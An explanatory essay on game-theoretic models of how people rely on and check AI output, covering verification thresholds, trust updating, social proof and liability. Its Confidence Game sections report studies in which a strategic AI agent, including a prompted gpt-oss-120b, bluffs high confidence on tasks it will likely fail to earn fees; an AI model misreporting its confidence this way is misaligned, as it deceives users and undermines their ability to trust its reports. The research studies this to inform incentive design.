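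A score for the clerk's choice shows only whether her belief is above or below her threshold. If the threshold is 0.875, a clerk who thinks "low" drafts are right 10% of the time and one who thinks 80% will both check them and earn the same points. Their expected Brier scores differ, at 0.49 and 0.28. The Brier score measures how well a belief would guide choices across all possible stakes. If a researcher draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and deducts the threshold for accepting a wrong draft and one minus the threshold for checking a right one, the average deduction is exactly half the Brier score.

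But a person with accurate beliefs can still choose badly. The clerk who bears 2 of the 10 in losses may know that "low" drafts are right 60% of the time, get the best possible Brier score, and still accept them. To reduce blind acceptance, a designer has to score the choice or change who bears the loss. Scoring beliefs is more useful for finding out why a person relies too much on the AI.

The two kinds of scoring can interfere with each other. Arghal and colleagues note that proper scoring rules may lose their guarantee of honesty when the outcome depends on the resulting decision or the forecaster has a stake in it. Suppose the insurer requires a check whenever the clerk's stated figure is below 87.5%. If she believes the right figure is 85%, stating 88% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0009 and saves her from doing a check.

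### Whether this is a game at all

A sceptic can object that an AI with a fixed signalling rule has no preferences and doesn't respond to anything, so the clerk isn't playing a game with it, just as a farmer isn't playing a game with the weather. Hila explains the distinction behind this objection. In decision theory, a *state* is something outside the agent's control, such as whether an AI will hallucinate. In a game, the states that one player faces include the other player's actions.

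There is also a simple one-person account of reliance. Slides from the Origen Workshop compare the expected payoff of relying on the model with that of relying on oneself, given a reward for being right and a loss for being wrong. Because the reward and loss are the same in both cases, a person should rely on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. She updates her confidence in both the model and herself as she goes. The account leaves out the cost of checking, but that is easy to add, as in the threshold formula, which also requires no second player.

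The best reply is that the other player is whoever designs the interface. The insurer that sets k has a stake in the outcome and has to anticipate the clerk's response, since a penalty of 1 achieves nothing and one of 25 achieves too much. In this game the insurer moves first and the clerk responds, and the AI is not a player. The same holds for a provider that chooses a signalling rule with its fees in mind. The insurer and the provider may be different companies with different aims, so the interface may not have a single designer.

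How much the reply achieves depends on how far the parties' interests differ. If the designer and the user share all costs and benefits, the designer's task is to find the display and feedback with the lowest total cost, and game theory adds little beyond vocabulary. When the clerk bears 2 of the 10, game theory adds the constraint that the insurer can choose only among policies she would adopt.

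The reply is weaker on repetition. In a repeated game, each player can reward or punish the other in later rounds. The clerk can ignore the marks for a week, but a fixed rule will not change in response, so her rounds are a learning process rather than a repeated game. Repeated play in the full sense begins when the provider revises its rule in response to how people use it. This happens perhaps once per release, and each clerk makes thousands of decisions in between. The proposal by Doula and colleagues is therefore more accurately called a "repeated mechanism" than a "repeated game".

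The one-person and two-player views can also lead to different predictions. Suppose researchers show two groups the same marks with the same feedback, but tell only one group that the provider earns a fee for every draft accepted unread. If users treat the marks like a weather forecast whose record they know, learning about the fee should make no difference. If they see the marks as the provider's strategic choice, the group told about the fee should check more, at least until its own experience shows that the marks are reliable.

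## How a user's reliance changes from round to round

The clerk's trust in the "high" mark depends on her experience with drafts that carried it. A *Beta distribution* is a simple way to represent her belief because it works like two running counts, one of "high" drafts that were right and one of those that were wrong. The mean is the first count divided by the total, and it is her estimate of the chance that the next "high" draft is right.

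Suppose a new clerk starts with Beta(8, 2), as if she had already seen eight right drafts and two wrong ones. Her estimate is 0.80. That is below the acceptance threshold of 0.875, so she opens "high" drafts, although 95% of them are right. Each one that passes her check adds one to the first count. After six in a row she has Beta(14, 2), her estimate reaches 14/16 = 0.875, and she stops checking. (At exactly the threshold she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she accepts.)

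*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes the same kind of learning. In its model, perceived reliability is a weighted average of the reliability people were told and the share of correct answers they have seen, with the stated reliability weighted as if it were a fixed number of answers. The new clerk behaves as if someone had told her "80%" and she gave that figure the weight of ten drafts.

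Once she stops checking, her belief can change only if she gets feedback. Without it, her belief stays at Beta(14, 2) however many drafts she accepts, even if a software update makes them much worse. With per-item feedback, the first visible error moves her belief to Beta(14, 3). Her estimate falls to 14/17, or about 0.82, and she starts checking again. She then needs seven correct drafts in a row before she stops checking, because an estimate of 0.875 requires seven correct drafts for every wrong one.

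This calculation overestimates the AI's accuracy because the clerk's checks miss one error in five, so a draft that passes may still be wrong. Allowing for missed errors raises the number of clean checks she needs to reach the threshold from six to eight. If she ignores them, she will eventually stop checking drafts that are right only 84.4% of the time, because 87.5% of them pass.

A long record of correct drafts also makes her slow to react when accuracy drops. Suppose she gets per-item feedback and sees 200 more correct drafts, which takes her to Beta(214, 2), and accuracy then drops to 60%. She will accept about 91 more drafts, 36 of them wrong, before her estimate falls below the threshold. The Beta model gives a draft from last year the same weight as one from this morning, which makes sense only if quality never changes. A clerk who gave less weight to old drafts would react sooner.

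Some tasks give users feedback even if nobody designed them to. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that many AI applications let people see almost at once whether the AI was right. For example, a programmer sees the code crash, but a clerk who has refused a valid claim usually doesn't find out about the mistake so quickly.

### What a check is worth later

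Without feedback, users correct excessive distrust but not excessive trust. A clerk who underrates the "high" drafts keeps opening them and discovers how good they are. But if the drafts are right only 80% of the time, about one new clerk in four will still find that the first six are right. She then stops checking and never learns that the drafts are less accurate than she thinks. Each draft she accepts has an expected cost 0.6 higher than if she had checked it.

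The threshold formula leaves out this danger because it includes only a check's value for the current draft. A check also gives her information about later drafts. At Beta(14, 2), she thinks there is one chance in eight that the next draft is wrong, so a check has a 10% chance of finding an error. If it does, her estimate drops to 14/17, and the expected cost of checking is then 0.41 lower per draft than that of accepting. The information from this one check is therefore worth about 0.04 for each later "high" draft, or about 4 over the next hundred. That is four times the cost of the check, so a clerk who considers only the current draft will check too little.

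Statisticians call this a trade-off between exploring and committing. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) argues that it arises in any system where the AI shapes what people see, and that much research on human-AI collaboration leaves out exploration.

When users get feedback on every item, accepting a draft is as informative as checking it, so checking has no extra value and the simple threshold is the correct rule. Experiments with per-item feedback, such as the one by Doula and colleagues, therefore can't show whether people explore enough when they have to check drafts to get information.

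In an office without such feedback, the clerk can use spot checks instead. Opening one "high" draft in twenty at random costs her an extra 0.03 per "high" draft while the marks are good. If accuracy fell to 80%, she would find the first error after about six spot checks, or 125 "high" drafts. This is slow, but she might never find an error without spot checks.

Checking may also maintain a clerk's ability to catch errors. In the model in *Verification Learning Theory*, every check strengthens a person's grasp of the rule the case calls for, while reading an explanation without checking strengthens it only a small fraction as much. If that is right, the longer a clerk goes without checking, the fewer errors she will catch when she starts again.

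### Trust as reduced monitoring

A user can stop checking an AI system regularly once it has a good record, but still make some spot checks. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) compares this strategy with simpler ones in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version with an AI system, a sales chatbot might defect by pushing an overpriced warranty.

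Han and colleagues add a payoff penalty for checking what the other player did. Two of their five strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, never check. *Tit-for-tat* copies the other player's last move, so it must check every round. The trusting strategy begins as tit-for-tat, but once the other player has cooperated three times more than it has defected, it cooperates every round and checks only one round in four. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. The fifth strategy, designed to exploit trust, cooperates until it has earned the other player's trust and defects from then on.

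With the standard settings, mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1 per round, each check subtracts 0.25, and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. Against a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 to checks and the trusting strategy loses about 3.7. Against the exploiter, the trusting strategy loses 1 per round until it checks, which takes four rounds on average. If it checked only one round in 25, the exploitation would last about 21 rounds.

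Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. The trusting strategy is the most common when a check costs up to about 0.3. When checks cost nothing, tit-for-tat does about as well, and when they cost a great deal, players who always defect take over. Trust does best in long relationships. In games of about 20 rounds, it succeeds when the stakes are moderate, but when they are enormous, exploiters dominate because a single betrayal yields so much. Trust also does best with an intermediate rate of spot checks, since frequent checks reduce the truster's payoff and rare ones invite exploitation.

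The follow-up paper, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), extends the comparison to two games with weaker conflicts of interest. The trusting strategy is common in all three games and increases cooperation most where the temptation to defect is high. Perret and colleagues also let players defect by accident. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accident sets off a series of retaliations, whereas a trusting player often fails to notice it and keeps cooperating.

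That last advantage doesn't carry over to the clerk, because a wrong draft costs the insurer the same whether or not she notices it, and an AI with a fixed signalling rule does not retaliate. The argument about the cost of checking does carry over, and it favours checking even more strongly in her case. A check in these games only provides information, since it reveals a defection too late to undo it, while the clerk's check can also fix the draft. In both models, the researchers set how many rounds of good behaviour a player requires and how often it checks afterwards, so the models don't show what those numbers should be. Players also can't regain trust once they have lost it.

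People seem to check less as a relationship goes on. Perret and colleagues cite an investment-game experiment in which participants checked their partners less in later rounds and when checking cost money. In the user study of *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 3.62 before the task to 5.54 during it, and participants checked less in the second half of the session, although they described themselves as careful checkers. By then they were also tired and hurrying to finish, so trust may not have been the reason.

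Experienced users of AI agents come closer to spot-checking them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users of the company's coding agent more often let it proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. These users may have been different from the start, since people who dislike supervising an agent closely may be more likely to keep using it.

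### How people react to confident mistakes

Some controlled evidence on how trust changes comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

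In the main comparison, the control group saw only answers with sensible confidence scores. Another group saw ten of these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more sensible ones. This group's bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group. Five right answers with very low confidence did less damage to people's trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

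| Confident errors | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet after question 40 | Right judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such errors, people could eventually judge the answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet less on their judgements. When the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell on both kinds of question, though more on the kind with the errors.

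Even a perfectly rational learner would recover slowly, so the participants' slow recovery isn't necessarily an overreaction. Five errors would take the clerk from Beta(14, 2) to Beta(14, 7), and she would then need 35 correct drafts in a row to reach her threshold. In the experiment, only about 12 of the last 45 answers had a confidence of 70% or more, so participants saw little new evidence about confident answers. Sessions also took less than seven minutes on average, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the damage would have lasted until the next day.

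People may also give failures more weight than successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a Beta distribution with separate weights for the two. If an error counted three times as much as a success, one error would take the clerk from Beta(14, 2) to Beta(14, 5), and she would need 21 correct drafts in a row, instead of seven, before she stopped checking.

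Others may not update at all after a given round. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether new evidence changes a person's stated belief from how much the belief changes. This matters for the clerk because a belief that shifts a little after every draft and one that stays the same for weeks and then jumps may have the same average but lead her to check at different times.

### A week with gig drivers

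In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied gig drivers over a longer period, as they made decisions that affected their income. The researchers gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. The drivers used it for seven days within two weeks and answered a short survey after each day's driving.

Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least what it predicted. The difference started at about half a point on a five-point scale and shrank by about 0.12 points a day. The Beta model predicts this decline, since each new day matters less as the record grows. But only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, so the difference could also have shrunk because disappointed drivers left and those who stayed reacted less to a bad day.

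A good day also raised the estimated chance that a driver would keep relying on the tool by 21 percentage points, with reported trust held constant. Trust itself had no significant effect on reliance. The measure of reliance is rough because Chen and colleagues counted a driver who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool.

Drivers who saw daily estimates, or ranges with cautious wording, kept relying on the tool more than those who saw a single weekly figure, though they did not trust it more.

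First impressions may have mattered. Drivers who found the first day's estimate accurate ended the study with trust about half a point higher, but with so few drivers the difference could be chance. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. Early experience has a similar effect on the clerk, whose first six drafts determine whether she keeps checking.

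### Delayed feedback and misplaced blame

The drivers knew by evening what they had earned, but much of the feedback in office work arrives later and covers many decisions at once. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied delayed feedback with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Each of 26 participants played six games as a commander with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score.

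The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did better when they sent out defending aircraft late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game many players delayed their attack and kept the same defence. After bad games, players who had attacked early changed their timing significantly more often than those who had attacked late, but this difference did not appear after good games. Heavy losses also made players more cautious overall, while mild losses had no clear effect.

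Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and so the wrong adviser. They infer this from how people played, and the players may instead have thought that holding back the attack would help the defence. The sample is also small, with 26 people and five changes of game each. Still, the clerk could make the same mistake. Under the separating policy, 5.9 errors per hundred drafts get past her, 3.5 in "high" drafts she accepted and 2.4 in "low" drafts she checked. If the "high" drafts got worse, she would see only that complaints had risen. She might respond by spending longer on the "low" drafts, which already look suspicious, and keep accepting the "high" ones.

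### When everyone else has stopped checking

The clerk also learns from coworkers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Each person estimates how often the AI is right, partly right or wrong. Verifying an answer shows which it was, while accepting it gives weaker evidence that tends to make the AI look better than it is. People usually choose the option that seems best to them, with some randomness. Because they follow programmed rules, the results show what could happen and are not observations of any workplace.

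When simulated colleagues only share their experiences of the AI, their levels of trust become more alike but the average amount of overreliance hardly changes. It rises when accepting unchecked answers becomes more attractive because others are doing it. Biswas calls this *social proof*, and a simplified version of the model shows how it can tip a whole group. Let u be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, s the strength of social proof, a the advantage of being careful, and θ how consistently people choose the better option. The group settles where

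u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − a)))

The right-hand side is the share of people who want to accept without checking when they see a share u doing so. The group can have two stable states only if, at some point, an extra 1% of people accepting leads more than another 1% to join them. The curve's steepest slope is θs/4, so this requires θs > 4. The advantage of being careful must also be neither too large nor too small. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and a = 0.3, the same office could settle with about 7% or about 93% of people accepting without checking, depending on how many did so at the start.

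In Biswas's full simulation, the share of people who verified fell gradually from 29% to 0.2% as social proof rose from 0 to 0.6. There was no sudden jump because the simulated people differ from one another and their beliefs keep changing. A manager would find a gradual decline harder to notice than a sudden one.

Biswas then tested remedies in a setting with a poor AI, hard tasks and moderate social proof. The overreliance score counts unchecked use, weighted by how bad the accepted answers were.

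| Simulated change | Share who verify | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.49 |
| Make checking cheaper | 12% | Not reported |
| Weaken social proof | 17% | 0.39 |
| Make colleagues' checking visible | 100% | 0.00 |

Making checking visible appears to work much better than the other remedies, but that ranking may depend on how strong each one was. Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times the 0.3 of the social proof it had to overcome, and weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. In a separate analysis of the same setting, the effort of checking influenced overreliance more than any other factor. The simulation supports the narrower point that making checks easier may achieve little while everyone can see colleagues skipping them.

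Hila suggests another theoretical explanation for why a group might check too little, one that doesn't require imitation. In this account, careful and careless use of AI form a Prisoner's Dilemma, because everyone benefits when others check but each person saves effort by not checking.

The clerk's numbers can produce exactly this game. Suppose five clerks share the losses from all their errors equally, so that each bears 2 of the 10 that any mistake costs. Her expected cost, when each clerk handles one draft, is then:

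| | The other four check "low" drafts | The other four accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| She checks "low" drafts | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| She accepts everything | 0.78 | 1.55 |

She lowers her cost by 0.11 by accepting everything, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, each has a cost of 1.55 instead of 0.89.

Hila adds that competition can make the problem worse. Once most people delegate without checking, those who still check produce less and fall behind, so they face pressure to stop. Hila calls this *delegation lock-in*. It may not last, because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to judge the AI's work. In small groups, Hila expects open discussion to lead people to make commitments they feel bound to keep. Larger groups need rules, audits and penalties that change what each person gains from not checking.

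The two models imply different remedies. If clerks skip checks because their colleagues do, a screen that shows how often others check could restore the habit. If they skip checks because they bear only a fifth of the loss, each would still be 0.11 better off accepting everything, even with the screen, so the insurer would have to change the payoffs. An insurer could find out which model applies by showing the checking rate to some teams but not others, while keeping pay the same for both.

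## When the AI or its provider gains from being relied on

In the models of learning and imitation above, users change their habits but the meaning of the AI's marks stays the same, as it does under Doula and colleagues' fixed signalling rule. But a provider paid for each accepted draft has to weigh the extra fees it would earn by inflating the marks against the harm to its reputation. Arghal and colleagues model this trade-off in the Confidence Game, where the AI agent chooses what to report.

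### The Confidence Game

A programmer has a series of tasks, and for each one an AI coding agent reports either high or low confidence that it would succeed. She then delegates the task or does it herself. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her. Doing it herself takes effort worth 4 and always succeeds, which leaves her with 6. Delegating costs a fee of 1 and succeeds with probability p, which leaves her with 10p − 1 on average. Delegating is better for her when p is above 0.7. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

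Unlike the clerk, who can verify a finished draft, the programmer has to decide before the agent has done any work.

She can't see two of the agent's traits, its honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most fees. Ability is the share of tasks that are easy for the agent. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.9 on an easy task and 0.3 on a hard one.

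The theory covers two rounds. In each round, the agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it and sends its report. The programmer then decides whether to delegate, and she sees whether the agent succeeds only if she does. She then updates her beliefs about both traits. She considers only the current round, so she never delegates just to find out how good the agent is. The agent weighs this round's fee against the next round's.

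### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

Suppose the programmer believes that even strategic agents report truthfully. She then takes every high report to mean that the task is easy, and easy tasks still fail one time in ten. If a delegated task fails, she attributes the failure to bad luck and thinks no worse of the agent's honesty.

A strategic agent with a hard task then has no reason to avoid reporting high confidence. It earns the fee at once, and its likely failure will look like bad luck. Reporting low confidence would earn nothing now and make the agent look less able, because less able agents have more hard tasks. The strategic agent therefore *bluffs*, reporting high confidence on a hard task, and the programmer's belief turns out to be wrong. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting fails in this way in both rounds, though for the first round they set aside equilibria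 in which both players could do better in the last round. A failure is evidence of dishonesty only if the user already suspects that some agents bluff.

### When a high report is still worth following

In the last round, the agent has no reputation left to protect. If the programmer delegates only after high reports, every strategic agent reports high. High reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents. Arghal and colleagues' *trust index* is the odds that a high report comes from an easy task in this situation. If A is the agent's average ability and h is the programmer's belief that it is honest, the index is

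A / ((1 − h) × (1 − A))

She should delegate only if the index is at least

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 2

Suppose average ability is 0.6. If she thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest, the index is 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 3. Three in four high reports then come from easy tasks, so a delegated task succeeds with probability 0.75, and she delegates. If she puts the chance of honesty at 10%, the index is only 1.67, and a task with a high report succeeds with probability 0.625. This is just below her threshold, so she never delegates. She follows a high report only if she thinks the chance of honesty is at least 25%.

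Ability can make up for dishonesty. With an average ability of 0.7, the index would be 2.6 even if she thought the agent had only a 10% chance of being honest rather than strategic, and she would still follow its high reports.

### How reputation limits bluffing

In the first round, a bluff may lose the agent its next fee. For example, suppose the programmer thinks the agent is equally likely to be able, in which case 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, in which case 40% are. If strategic agents bluff on every hard task, her beliefs change as follows.

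| What she has seen | Chance that it is honest | Chance that it is able | Trust index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 3.00 |
| High report, then success | 45% | 63% | 3.25 |
| High report, then failure | 15% | 38% | 1.38 |
| Low report | 100% | 25% | No upper limit |

A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents send more high reports than honest ones. A low report proves that the agent is honest, since no strategic agent would send one.

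If the programmer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest, the agent's reputation is what Arghal and colleagues call *fragile*, meaning that the programmer keeps following its high reports after a success but stops after a failure. In this example, reputations are fragile when the programmer's belief in the agent's honesty is between 25% and about 78%. A bluff earns the agent a fee now but has a 0.7 probability of losing it the next one, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if this round's fee is worth more to it than 0.7 times the next one.

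A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, because always bluffing would lose it too many future fees. It doesn't stop bluffing entirely, because failures would then look like bad luck again and bluffing would be safe. It bluffs at the rate that leaves the programmer exactly undecided after one failure, and she forgives some failures but not others. That rate is 29% of hard tasks when she thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest and 67% when she thinks it is 70% likely, so the agent bluffs more the more she trusts it. Making such an agent still more patient increases the share of failures she forgives but doesn't reduce its bluffing.

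Above 78%, the agent's reputation is *robust*, because the programmer will still follow its high reports after a failure. A strategic agent then bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees. A reputation is *exposed* if the agent loses it after a high report even when the agent succeeds at the task. In that case, the agent bluffs on every hard task only if it values this round's fee more than the next round's. Exposed reputations don't occur in the programmer's example, and they occur only in a narrow range of beliefs in the researchers' setting.

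These results assume that the user delegates only after a high report. Strategic agents may also *under-report*, or report low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents make that difficult because they report high on every easy task. To offset this, strategic agents must report high more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by a margin of at least h / (1 − h), where h is the user's belief that the agent is honest. The margin is one third when h is 25%, and it becomes impossible when h is above 50% because it would have to exceed 1. Under-reporting therefore requires a user who thinks that most agents are strategic and trusts low reports at least as much as high ones, which few customers are likely to do for long.

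### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues tested the theory on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so any false report came from the incentives rather than a poor estimate. The prompt also described the user's beliefs and the payoffs, and assigned the model the role of a strategic, able agent. The model had to write down each report's expected payoffs before choosing one. The researchers collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of beliefs and patience.

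The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. The theory predicts even more of this kind of bluffing. In cases where a strategic agent should always bluff at the highest weight on the current fee, the model bluffed 72% of the time. Its stated payoffs show that it bluffed less because it underestimated the fees it would earn. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68% on average. When its reputation was robust and the next fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half of that fee. A model that predicted the user more accurately would presumably bluff more.

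Another experiment used real mathematics questions, for which the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, outside the game, it stated an average confidence of 82.2% and got 72.6% of the answers right, so it was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points. Inside the game, this gap doubled to 19.2 points on the same questions. Only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from worse answers, and the researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. Better evidence of distortion is that the model's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When asked plainly, the model was on average 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but the difference fell to 13.9 points in the game, where more than half of its reports were exactly 100%.

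### What misreporting costs the user

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, with the behaviour seen in the first experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% would be unrecoverable however well she understood the agent's reporting, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

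The programmer's last round shows which losses she can recover by understanding the agents and which she can't. She gets 6 working alone and would average 7.2 with an honest agent. If half of all agents are strategic and always report high, she averages 6.4. She loses two thirds of the 1.2 gain from an honest agent, and understanding the agents doesn't help, because following their high reports is still her best choice. If nine agents in ten are strategic, she averages 5.76 by following high reports, which is worse than having no AI. Once she understands the agents, she stops delegating and gets 6, which recovers the 0.24 she was losing compared with working alone, but not the 1.2 an honest agent would have added.

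The 68% figure depends on several assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed full bluffing in the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. Their user is a formula that applies the laws of probability perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond. The incentive is also artificial, since the researchers prompted the model to maximize its fees and told it that a strategic agent need not tell the truth. Other wordings of the prompt produced bluffing rates of up to 86% and losses of up to 85%. The experiment shows that a model will misreport confidence it knows to be low when a prompt rewards it, but not how often commercial assistants acquire such an incentive in training.

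### Advisers that exaggerate by a fixed amount

The cheap-talk experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggests that models often don't use the strategic skill they have. The eight models usually stated the true number plus their own bias, whereas the theory predicts that they would name only a broad range. In the insurance version, an AI with a bias of 0.12 would say 0.62 when the policy covers 0.50.

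A clerk who knows the AI's bias can subtract it and recover the exact answer, so the AI gains nothing by exaggerating. But a clerk who takes the advice at face value pays the amount the AI is biased toward. The models' messages were highly informative, but they can still mislead a user who trusts them.

The models behaved almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or told them to maximize their own payoff. But when told how many ranges the theory allows, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the size of the bias, while the other models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models are capable of strategic vagueness but don't use it unless asked.

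The gpt-oss-120b results look worse partly because its reports in the main experiment could take only two values. A false high report therefore looks exactly like a truthful one, and users cannot correct for the exaggeration. A percentage scale allows finer distinctions, but it ends at 100%, where many of the model's reports on the mathematics questions clustered. Both experiments also suggest that a model's honesty under one prompt is a poor guide to its honesty under another.

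### Paying for accurate reports

Penalizing a provider for misleading percentages, even with a proper scoring rule, may not keep it honest if it has a stake in the clerk's decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, showed that the rule then has to compensate for that stake. The simplest way to do this for the clerk's provider is to take back the fee on each accepted draft, or never to pay it. A flat subscription would eliminate the per-draft fee, although the provider might still inflate its percentages to make the product seem more useful before renewal.

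If the stake remains, some misreporting is unavoidable. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports its chance of success. The agent is scored for accuracy but also benefits if its report wins it approval to act. An approval rule that accepts good cases and refuses bad ones has to change sharply somewhere, and agents just below that point gain a lot from a small exaggeration. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with the report, then under the Brier score all agents whose reports had room to rise would exaggerate by the same amount. A reader could subtract that amount, like the fixed bias in the cheap-talk experiment. But a linear rule would approve many bad cases and refuse many good ones.

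Lovén and Tarkoma accept the exaggeration and set a higher bar for approval. Suppose approval is worthwhile when the true chance of success is at least 0.4, and is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of the Brier score. If the bar were 0.4, an agent with a true chance of 0.2 would claim 0.4, because this adds only (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04 to its penalty. If the bar is 0.7 instead, an agent with a true chance of 0.3 would add 0.16 to its penalty by claiming 0.7, so it tells the truth and doesn't get approval. An agent with a true chance of 0.5 adds only 0.04, so it claims 0.7 and gets approval. At exactly 0.4, the extra penalty is 0.09, equal to the value of approval.

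The bar thus sorts every agent correctly, even though all those between 0.4 and 0.7 claim 0.7. The designer has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, but not how common good and bad cases are. However, the reports are not calibrated, so anyone who used the 70% figure for another purpose, such as setting aside money for mistakes, would be misled.

The same scheme would be harder to apply at the clerk's threshold of 0.875, which leaves little room for a higher bar. If a draft is right 87.5% of the time, overstating its reliability adds at most 0.0156 to the expected Brier penalty, even when the provider claims certainty. The scheme therefore works for every possible draft only if the provider pays at least 64 times the fee per unit of the Brier score. If all drafts are right either 95% or 60% of the time, as in the running example, about 8 times the fee is enough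 to stop the provider from passing off weak drafts as strong ones. A logarithmic score would also solve the problem in principle, because its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited, but few providers would sign a contract on those terms.

Any such scheme also needs outcomes, and the insurer doesn't know whether the drafts that its clerk accepted unread were right.

### Who should be liable for mistakes

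Liability makes someone pay for the harm itself, so it can also affect how accurate the AI is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an AI firm that decides how much to invest in accuracy and an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who decides whether to use the AI and whether to verify its advice. The expert can't see how much the firm has invested. The AI in this model gives no confidence signal, so the model addresses the quality of the advice but not whether an AI signals its confidence honestly.

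If the expert is liable for harm to clients, she has the right incentives to use and check the AI, but the firm has no reason to invest. If the firm is liable, it invests more, but she checks less. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable is better only when her checks are critical. Once the underlying technology improves enough, it is better to make the firm liable and do without checks.

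The clerk example roughly shows when that happens. If the insurer bears the losses, its clerk follows the separating policy and the expected cost per draft is 0.89. If the provider bears all the losses, the clerk has no reason to check, and the expected cost rises to 1.55 at today's accuracy. Provider liability is therefore better only if it makes the provider raise average accuracy from 84.5% to at least 91%, or higher once the cost of the improvement is included.

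Better checking can also weaken the provider's incentive to prevent errors. Each error that a liable provider prevents saves it 10 when nobody checks the "low" drafts, but only 2 on average when a clerk catches four errors in five. De Chiara and colleagues find that making people better at supervising the AI can inefficiently reduce its accuracy. Better technology can also do harm if it leads people to stop checks that are still worthwhile.

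Holding the firm liable can even discourage use of the AI. An expert who cares about her reputation may foresee that she won't bother to check the AI's output when someone else pays for the damage, and so avoid using it.

A compromise is to make the provider liable only if the clerk checked its advice. This works well in the clerk example. The insurer would bear an expected loss of 4 on each "low" draft accepted unread, so its clerk would spend 1 on a check. On a "high" draft the expected loss is only 0.5, so she would accept it. The provider would pay for the errors she missed when she checked, which would give it some reason to prevent them. But a court would have to establish that she had checked, and a glance at the open file would look the same in the software's log. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the rule requires a lot of evidence.

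Some firms accept liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, and suggest that such a promise can commit the firm to preventing infringements. An AI provider could similarly offer to cover losses from drafts it marks "high". It would then pay for each inflated mark, provided somebody discovers the error.

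### Reputation and outside estimates

Reputation works without contracts or courts, but only if users find out about mistakes. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) argues that the reliability of many AI services is hard to observe even after use. Economists call such a service a *credence good*. Car repair is a familiar example, since most drivers can't tell whether they needed the new part.

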